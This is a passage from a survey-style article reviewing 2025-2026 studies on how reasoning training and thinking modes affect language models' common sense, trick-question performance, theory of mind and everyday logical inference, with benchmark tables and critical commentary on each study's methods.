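| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

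LIMO improved on all six tests and s1.1 on five, while the student with short answers got worse on five. The long-trace students' habit of reasoning at length also carried over to subjects outside mathematics, and it seems to have helped. On ARC-Challenge, the average answer grew from 254 tokens to 892 for LIMO and 1,856 for s1.1.

None of these six tests measures common sense. Zhou and colleagues tested common sense with WinoGrande, but only on 7-billion-parameter models without long-trace training. Five of these models were trained on mathematical or scientific text, questions or short solutions, and all five scored 1.0 to 5.5 points lower than matching models trained without that material.

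Huan and colleagues happened to audit LIMO and s1.1 as well, together with OpenThinker2-32B, which started from the same instruction-tuned model:

| Test (score in %) | Original | LIMO | s1.1 | OpenThinker2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MC-TACO | 75.3 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 43.8 |
| IFEval | 79.1 | 75.9 | 52.8 | 45.5 |
| HaluEval | 77.5 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 59.6 |

The two studies are compatible, because training on long mathematics traces can improve a model on logic and science while its scores on common sense and instruction following fall.

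In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained six students on 7,000 or 17,000 long traces about mathematics and code, adjusting either all the parameters or a small fraction of them. The students scored between 70.6% and 78.4% on instruction following, down from 78.7% before training, and between 46.7% and 49.5% on school science, compared with 49.4% before. MMLU scores mostly rose. The clearest loss was on grade-school mathematics in several languages, where scores fell from 42.3% to between 30.1% and 38.7%. The students kept most of their general abilities, but the study did not include a test of everyday common sense.

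Several differences could explain why some imitators lose so much more than others.

Greater model size seems to protect instruction following more reliably than common sense as measured by MC-TACO. Training with the s1.1 recipe lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 39.8 points and a 32-billion-parameter model's by 26.3. But on MC-TACO, the larger model lost slightly more, 5.9 points against 4.6. With the OpenThinker2 recipe, the 32-billion-parameter model also lost more on MC-TACO than the 7-billion-parameter one, 31.5 points against 21.6.

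The number of training traces cannot fully explain the differences between the students' scores. Among the three 32-billion-parameter students, OpenThinker2 trained on by far the most traces and lost the most on MC-TACO. But LIMO and s1.1 trained on similar numbers of traces and had very different IFEval scores. And when Li and colleagues trained all the parameters on traces from one teacher, the student with 17,000 traces followed instructions better than the one with 7,000.

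**Starting checkpoint.** The students in the controlled study started from a base model, so the only example answers they trained on were to mathematics problems. The students in LIMO, s1.1 and Li and colleagues' study had already learned to handle ordinary requests. That earlier training may have helped, although OpenThinker2 had it too and its scores still fell sharply.

**Length of training.** *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model as the controlled study and a Qwen3-32B teacher. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics traces, the student was much better at mathematics than the base model but worse at following instructions. With eight passes, many scores fell early and later recovered, and the final student beat the base model on IFEval (68.9% against 64.2%), HaluEval (72.8% against 54.7%) and GPQA Diamond (63.3% against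 44.1%). Answers became very long early in training and shortened as the scores recovered.

The students in the controlled study made only 1.5 passes through the training data, so Huan and colleagues may have tested them near their worst point. Repetition itself seems to matter. With the number of training updates held equal, Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through 2,560 traces gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. They did not run MC-TACO or any other common-sense test, so their study doesn't show whether common sense recovers too. The two groups also reported different HaluEval scores for the untrained base model, 35.7% and 54.7%, a gap larger than many of the effects in dispute.

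### What seems to carry over

If mathematics training helps on other subjects, it presumably teaches something more general than mathematics. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting the reasoning traces used for training. Correct traces raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Traces that ended in wrong answers still gave 63.1%, but traces with all their steps shuffled gave only 56.1%. The student models apparently learned more about how to organise a long attempt, including when to check their work and when to try another approach, than about particular facts.

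A model can learn such a procedure from very narrow material. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter base model on long traces from Countdown, a game of making a target number out of other numbers. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%, but its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 61.3%.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, removed mathematics altogether. They gave a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model extra training on four kinds of logic puzzle and then tested it on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The share of problems that the model solved at least once was:

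| Stage | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After imitating a teacher's puzzle traces | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions (in place of the ordinary kind) | 36% |

With only 100 problems, each increase of six or seven points could be luck, but the total gain of 20 points is less likely to be. A classifier that labelled parts of the reasoning found almost no tentative guesses or backtracking on the mathematics problems before training, but both appeared after the imitation stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%, while making chains of calculation and checking longer. The bonus restored much of the lost guessing and backtracking.

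In both puzzles and mathematics, a solver can propose a step, check it against fixed rules and take it back. Someone judging how another person feels has no such rules, so when training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics, that is weak evidence that it would also improve the model's social common sense.

Some transfer may also occur because a base model already has abilities that it rarely uses, and many kinds of reinforcement learning may bring them out. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, with a program checking its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, with a second model scoring its replies without reference answers.

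| Test (score in %) | Base model | Mathematics practice | Conversation practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Conversation practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, but mathematics practice improved conversation much less. An error analysis found that the MATH-500 gains came mainly from better reasoning and only slightly from tidier answer formats. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate mathematics solutions, fell to 10.1% on GPQA Diamond. Random guessing would score 25%, so this copy must often have failed to give a usable answer.

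The 6.3-point gain on MC-TACO in the controlled study may also have come from the base model learning to use common sense it already had, rather than acquiring more. Reinforcement learning on mathematics brought the 14-billion-parameter base model to 74.0%. This is close to the 74.9% that Qwen3-14B, which had ordinary instruction tuning as well as reasoning training, scored with thinking off.

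## Everyday situations and trick questions

A trick question about daily life usually depends on a fact everyone knows but includes a detail that suggests a wrong answer. A model can therefore have the necessary common sense and still fail to use it. Large models have become much better at such questions since 2024. Thinking before answering explains some of that progress, but its measured effect varies widely between models and tests.

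### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, each with six options. In an invented question of this type, Nadia puts two eggs on a tray every minute for three minutes and then turns the tray upside down. How many eggs are on the tray? Multiplying two by three gives six, but the correct answer is zero because the eggs fall off when she turns the tray over.

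In November 2025, the test's public leaderboard, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, listed OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, at 41.7% and Google's new Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead among models in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

Models have since passed the human average. When the browser company Tabbit copied the leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%. Their lead over the human average is within sampling error, because each of the nine people answered only 25 questions.

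Reasoning training alone cannot account for the rise from 41.7% to 86.6%, because o1-preview was already a reasoning model. Later models also differ from it in size, pretraining data and other training, and their developers have had two years to learn from this kind of question. Closely related models give a better idea of what reasoning adds:

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
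|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 44.9% | 46.4% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 18.9% | 30.9% | +12.0 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 26.3% | 39.6% | +13.3 |

Only the Claude comparison uses the same model in two modes. The DeepSeek and Kimi gains include the effects of everything that changed in the later training. Models also write out some working in the runs without reasoning, because the standard prompt, which Epoch AI reproduces, includes an instruction to think step by step.

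Other improvements can matter as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no thinking mode, yet its score rose from 27.5% to 41.4% between its June and October 2024 versions, a bigger gain than any in the table. Two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored 18.1% and 22.8%, well below the 34.5% of GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training.

GPT-4o scored 17.8% on SimpleBench, less than the older GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1%. The SimpleBench team suggested that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for mathematics and code in a way that weakened its broader reasoning. This is only a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

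The effect of thinking is harder to isolate in some newer models. The blogger 3h4x (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5* that the model returns an error if a user tries to switch thinking off.

### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared two models with thinking on and off. The test has 100 questions in 20 categories, each with its own kind of trap. In one question, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google a solution or call the provider. Models answer in their own words, and another model marks the answers. Tang also ran the test in Chinese.

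| Model | English, thinking off | English, thinking on | Chinese, thinking off | Chinese, thinking on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Thinking did not consistently help GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Tang describes it as a modest benefit because it added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 in English. In Chinese, the two models scored 5.0 and 3.3 points lower with thinking on.

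The changes within categories look much larger. Thinking raised Claude's score by 33.3 points on questions about social intent, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions that invite a common mistake about physics.

These figures are based on very few answers. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, which would give 1,000 answers per model, but the results list only 300, which fits three runs. The category changes also fit three runs, because they are all multiples of 6.7 points, or one answer in 15. GPT-5.4's 26.7-point drop is therefore a difference of four answers, and Claude's 33.3-point gain a difference of five. With only five questions in a category, a model loses 20 points if it gets one question wrong instead of right in all three runs.

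Tang calls the pattern an "overthinking paradox" because extra reasoning helps a model reconsider a literal reading but can also lead it to abandon a correct first answer. That may happen, but thinking often helped and hurt the two models on different kinds of questions. On questions about the scope of a word, such as "exactly" or "at least", thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 20.0. Both models gained at least 20 points in only two categories, social intent and answers that are already stated in the question.

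Tang did not give the test to people. All eight models got three of the questions wrong in every run, and without human answers it is hard to tell whether those questions are difficult or faulty.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a simple question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but many leading models recommended walking.

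In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Only 11 of the 53 chose "drive" on the first attempt. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models chose "drive" every time, 15 did so sometimes and 33 never did.

Models that chose "walk" typically explained that the distance was short and that walking would save fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still chose "walk". Some correct answers had reasoning that was no more sensible. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because, it argued, producing the food to fuel a walker would pollute more than the car. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

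Many people also get this question wrong. Wunderlich had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question with the same two choices, and 71.5% gave the right answer, "drive". Some of the others may have clicked carelessly, but a benchmark designer still cannot assume that people would score close to 100% on such questions.

Reasoning models did not always do better than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice, and Kimi K2 was never right. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, while Sonar Pro was right four times. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model with no thinking mode, was right every time. Wunderlich used the providers' default settings, so some reasoning models may have done little thinking.

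### How distance and purpose affect the answer

A single question cannot show whether a model that says "drive" has understood why the car is needed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For seven open models, they calculated

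score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive score favours walking. For example, a score of +2.2 means that the model considers "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive".

If the need for the car settled the question, a model's score for the car wash would be negative and would hardly change with distance. None of the models behaved like this. As the distance grew, their scores for the car wash fell in much the same way as their scores for the coffee shop. The purpose of the trip mainly moved the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount:

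car wash score at a given distance ≈ coffee shop score at that distance + shift

The shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. In six of the seven, it was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances. These models switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving at every distance, partly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. That preference was only +0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a shift of −2.5 brings it to about −1.6, which favours driving.

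Li, Zhang and colleagues measured these probabilities immediately after the question, before the models could write any reasoning. The curves show the models' initial preference, which a chain of thought might correct or make worse. In Wunderlich's test, where GPT-OSS-120B had to give reasons, it chose "drive" only once in ten attempts. The wording and answer format also differed between the two tests, so the reasoning may not have caused this result.

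The researchers also hid or replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip, which is the reason for taking the car, usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. How much the two effects differed depended heavily on the replacement text, so the distance curves are stronger evidence.

### Noticing when a requirement does not apply

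A model can get the car wash question right by always recommending the car. To catch this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change reverses the best answer. For example, someone collecting a couch needs a vehicle, but someone collecting a lamp may not. Five people checked each version of each question.

They then measured how well a model distinguishes the two versions:

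selectivity = share of cautious choices when the requirement applies − share when it does not

A cautious choice is one that would satisfy the requirement, such as taking the car. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always takes the car gets 0, even though it would score 100% on a test made only of questions like the car wash one. The table shows five of the ten models and the people who checked the questions:

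| | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but it often acted as if there were one when there wasn't. All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first. BrainBench has no matching questions without the trap, so it may overstate the common sense of a model that is simply cautious. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which most of the people it is based on agreed.

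Models still had trouble when an object had to be present at the destination. They made the correct choice on 73% of those questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other hidden requirements. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1's high selectivity does not show that its reasoning training helped, because the researchers did not test a version without that training. Adding an instruction to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013 in the four models they tried it on, including DeepSeek-R1. At least two of the four were already reasoning models, so the instruction may have added little to what they did by default.

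### Knowledge that models have but do not use

Models that recommend walking to the car wash have usually learned that the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it answered "walk" every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed, which is a strong hint but adds no new fact, the model corrected its answer in 95% of cases.

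Jo then tried several ways to prevent the mistake. One prompt required the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, so it had to state the goal before recommending anything. Another included facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway.

| Addition to the prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---:|
| None | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
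| The role and facts about the user | 6 |
| The role and an instruction to state the goal first | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |

Stating the goal helped much more than extra facts did. In all 17 correct answers, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there. A language model bases each new word on the text so far, so writing down a goal that mentions the car makes it more likely to answer "drive".

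It also matters whether the model reasons before it answers. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same goal-first prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off, and the model answered correctly all 100 times. Jo then placed the instruction inside the prompt of an interview-coaching app, which had more than 60 lines and encouraged the model to start with its main point. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. In one case the model recommended walking before it worked through the problem and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

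This repair has worked well on one question but may not work on others. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar instruction on their 100 pairs, asking models to break the goal into steps. Selectivity rose by 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, changed little for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and fell by 0.06 for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking models to list the conditions for success did not clearly help any of the four, and it made GPT-5.4 more likely to act on requirements that did not apply.

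A larger study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026), looked at what distracts models from such requirements. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that combine an impossible plan with numbers that invite a calculation. A request might ask for the quickest way to move water with a slotted spoon. A good answer points out the problem instead of doing the calculation.

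Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, while eight models avoided it in less than 30%. Models failed more often when the request contained more numbers. These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong reasoning model had got wrong.

The models sometimes identified the problem but proceeded anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task, more than 90% of the answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have.

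That conclusion is well supported for the retested cases, in which the model had already mentioned the problem. But the retest did not include the many cases in which the model never mentioned it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, carried out 59.7% of the requests without raising any objection. Some of those failures could come from missing knowledge.

Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to first check whether a task is feasible helped models avoid many more traps. But every request in the test contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Adding matching feasible requests would show whether the instruction helps models detect traps or just makes them object more often.

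On the car wash question, at least, models fail mainly because they do not use knowledge they already have. A chain of thought can help if it identifies the purpose of the trip before the model reaches an answer, but a long comparison of walking times and fuel costs will not help. This may be why reasoning helps so unevenly on trick questions, and why a model's common sense can seem to improve without any new knowledge.

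### Plainly easy questions

Reasoning models can also fail on questions that contain no trick. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, April 2025) introduced S1-Bench, a set of 422 very easy questions in English and Chinese. They cover simple reasoning, general knowledge, following instructions and analysing short texts, so only some of them test common sense. The set includes only questions that four ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts.

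The 28 reasoning models they tested wrote answers that were 13.8 times as long on average, at 578 tokens against 42. They often reached the right answer early and then kept checking it. The largest models lost almost no accuracy, but some smaller ones lost a lot:

| Model | Correct | Finished in the required format |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion student | 95.2% | 99.2% |
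| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion student | 81.5% | 97.6% |
| s1.1-7B | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The two columns show different kinds of failure. Nearly all of s1.1-7B's errors were answers it did not finish properly. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student finished almost every answer but got about one in six of the finished ones wrong. It scored lowest on general knowledge (75.2%) and highest on reasoning (86.3%). Small size alone does not explain these errors, since Qwen3-1.7B did very well with thinking on and about as well with it off.

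Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning may have made some models forget things. They could not confirm this for DeepSeek's student model, because they did not test the mathematics model it started from. In their error analysis, they also found cases where a model mentioned the right answer in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

Long reasoning is probably only part of this student model's problem. Three versions that were trained further and produced shorter reasoning scored 85.6% to 87.2%, up from 81.5%. But a version that skipped thinking on 91% of the questions scored only 60.1%, whereas skipping it should have raised the score if overthinking were the only cause.

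The strongest models of late 2026 still make occasional mistakes on elementary questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions, in groups of four similar ones. They built each group around a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once. Only 16 of the questions fall under common-sense and physical reasoning, and the rest cover skills such as counting, arithmetic and following rules.

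The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average was 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and similar questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks.

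## Social understanding and everyday inference

Some tests measure how well a model infers what other people think or what a speaker means. Thinking before answering raises scores on some of these tests and lowers them on others, even for the same model. Some of the losses seem to come from answers that run too long, and others from models taking everyday words in their strict logical sense.

### Theory of mind

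Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The classic test involves a false belief. Mina puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Raj moves them to a shelf. Where will Mina look when she comes back? Anyone who answers "the shelf" has confused their own knowledge with Mina's. This is a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief. A second-order question concerns a belief about a belief, such as where Raj expects Mina to look.

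*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with their closest counterparts on three multiple-choice tests. ToMBench covers many mental states, including beliefs, desires and emotions. ToMATO has questions about what two characters in a conversation think and feel. HiToM has stories in which people move an object and leave the room one by one, with questions that range from order zero (where the object really is) to the fourth order.

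| Without → with reasoning (score in %) | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7 → 80.3 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 60.7 → 54.7 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 60.7 → 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 67.4 → 72.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 75.4 → 77.5 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 68.0 |

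The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO. Their results on HiToM were mixed. Only the Qwen3 comparisons use the same weights on both sides, so the other pairs may differ in more than reasoning training. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

On ToMBench, thinking helped Qwen3-8B most with questions about beliefs, where its score rose from 65.6% to 83.3%. On ToMATO, most of the drop in the same model's score came from second-order questions. Its score fell from 66.0% to 51.8% on questions about what one character thought the other intended, but hardly changed on first-order questions about beliefs.

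The largest gap between sibling models is on HiToM. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 did almost equally well on questions about where the object really was, but on fourth-order questions R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%.

### Long answers and answer options

DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes social reasoning collapse. They argue that a step in mathematics can be checked before the next one, whereas extra thought about a person's mind tends to add noise and can overwrite a correct first impression.

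The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. If the limit applied to R1, a simpler explanation for many of its errors may be that it never finished those answers.

Their experiments with shorter thinking fit both explanations, because a model that stops early avoids overthinking and also reaches an answer. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above the 55.8% it got with thinking off. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

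Gong and colleagues also tried a more flexible rule, which ended the thinking when the model was about to write "wait" for the third time. This removed Qwen3-8B's loss on ToMATO, where it scored 70.0%, almost the same as with thinking off, and preserved its gain on ToMBench. However, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student lost 2.9 points on ToMBench under the same rule.

The answer options also seem to affect scores. HiToM questions can list up to 15 possible locations. Removing the list raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on from 48.1% to 62.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's score with thinking off from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues found reasoning traces in which a model searched for reasons to pick one of the options instead of following the story. A model that considers 15 options will also write more, so the token limit could also explain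 part of this difference.

They then hid the options until the model had finished thinking. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions are more open-ended. When asked why someone smiled, for example, a model can reach a sensible answer that matches none of the four options.

HiToM has a more basic weakness. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that one rule correctly answers about 95% of its questions: choose the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. The rule ignores everyone else's beliefs, yet it correctly answers 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. DeepSeek-V3's scores barely changed between the second and fourth orders, which would be odd if it were working through each layer of belief. HiToM may therefore reward models for using a shortcut instead of reasoning about beliefs.

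ToMATO passed the same check for shortcuts, so its results deserve more weight. They show small losses of 0.5 to 5.7 points, at least some of which disappear when the model thinks for less time.

### Where thinking helps

Two other studies from 2026 are more favourable to reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave a Claude model several psychological tests with thinking on and off. The model got full marks on the classic false-belief stories in both modes. On stories with several layers of belief, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

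The difference was larger on 14 new questions that each slightly altered a familiar test. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Counting such answers as half right, it scored 50%, compared with 71% with thinking on.

The whole gap comes from six questions on which the model got half marks with thinking off. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach, but does not give it a new kind of social understanding. The model failed the same four questions completely in both modes. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked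 this wrong, presumably because Adu would see the flower as soon as he came in.

Zhong and colleagues also trained models on social questions. They started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and used OpenToM, a set of stories about people's beliefs and attitudes in which they had found no shortcuts.

| Training on OpenToM | Score on OpenToM | Score on ToMATO |
|---|---:|---:|
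| None | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Imitating correct answers | 83.1% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without thinking | 78.7% | not given |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 89.1% | 70.4% |

The reinforcement-learning version trained with thinking scored 10.4 points higher on OpenToM than the version trained without it. Training with thinking also slightly improved performance on ToMATO, which the model had not been trained on, while imitation made it much worse. The models trained by imitation learned only final answers, so this comparison does not test reasoning distillation. It does show that a chain of thought can help with social questions when a model has been trained to use it on them. Reasoning models' trouble on ToMATO may come more from what they are usually trained on than from reasoning itself.

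### What follows from an everyday sentence

People also make inferences that standard logic does not allow, and reject some that it does. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) presents a test about these disagreements. The test has 200 items, 20 for each of ten inference patterns. It classifies each pattern by whether standard logic counts the inference as valid and whether people would ordinarily accept it. These criteria agree on four patterns and disagree on six.

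One pattern is "not A, therefore if A then B". In classical logic, "if A then B" means "A is false, or B is true, or both", so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Under this definition, "today is not Tuesday" implies "if today is Tuesday, the neighbours own a giraffe". Hardly anyone would accept this inference, because people expect the two halves of an "if" sentence to be related.

In the opposite pattern, an inference sounds obvious but is invalid in standard logic. An example is "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake." It sounds obvious because the speaker is offering a choice. In standard logic, though, the offer means only that at least one permitted outcome includes cake or fruit. That outcome could include only fruit, so it doesn't follow that cake is allowed.

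The next table shows how often models gave the everyday answer. The instruction-tuned models wrote a chain of thought because they were prompted to. The two Olmo models share a base model, as do the two Qwen3 models.

| Everyday answers | Both standards accept | Valid but odd | Natural but not valid | Both standards reject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3.1, reasoning | 100% | 22.5% | 34.6% | 100% |
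| Olmo 3.1, instruction-tuned | 100% | 42.5% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 100% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning | 100% | 2.5% | 12.1% | 100% |

The reasoning models answered every question correctly when logic and everyday inference support the same answer, and mostly gave the logical answer when the two differ. On the giraffe pattern, the four reasoning models gave the everyday answer 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 40.0% for the three instruction-tuned models. On the cake pattern, the averages were 36.3% for the reasoning models and 80.0% for the instruction-tuned models.

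Writing out a chain of thought can move a model's answers away from logic as well as towards it. One of the odd patterns resembles "You must post the letter, therefore you must post it or burn it". Instruction-tuned models rejected such inferences 3.3% of the time when they answered directly and 50.0% of the time with a chain of thought. On the cake pattern, a chain of thought lowered their share of everyday answers from 95.0% to 80.0%.

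### A different reading or a lost ability

A model could give the logical answer because it cannot see the everyday one, or because it thinks that the question is about logic. The prompt asked whether statement B "follows from" statement A, which is also how a logic exercise would put it. Ozeki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with extra instructions, and measured the result on the 120 items where the standards disagree:

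formalist bias = share of answers that follow logic − share that follow everyday judgement

If a model follows logic on 80 items and everyday judgement on 30, and answers "undetermined" on the other 10, its bias is (80 − 30) ÷ 120, or about +0.42. The bias ranges from −1, for a model that always follows everyday judgement, to +1, for one that always follows logic.

| Formalist bias | No extra instruction | Told to use everyday intuition | Told to use strict logic |
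|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3.1, reasoning | +0.36 | −0.50 | +0.86 |
| Olmo 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.37 | +0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | +0.45 | −0.52 | +0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | −0.27 | −0.65 | +0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.97 |

As Ozeki and colleagues emphasise, models moved towards everyday judgement less completely than towards logic, and GPT-OSS-120B still split its answers about evenly. But with a clear instruction, the Olmo reasoning model went from 30.6% everyday answers to 74.7%, overtaking its instruction-tuned sibling at 64.2%. The Qwen3 reasoning model reached 75.6%, compared with its sibling's 80.3%. Most of the original gap between these siblings therefore came from reading the question differently, not from an inability to make the everyday inference. A user would still notice the difference, since people seldom explain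 which kind of "if" they mean.

The test is also narrow, because all 20 items in a pattern have the same form and so cover much less of everyday inference than 20 unrelated questions would. A language model wrote most of the items, and experts in logic chose the best ones. The everyday labels come from well-known examples in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared these labels with the judgements of large numbers of people. Some readers may hesitate over another of the patterns labelled natural, "It might be raining, therefore it might not be raining".

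### "Some", "or" and indirect answers

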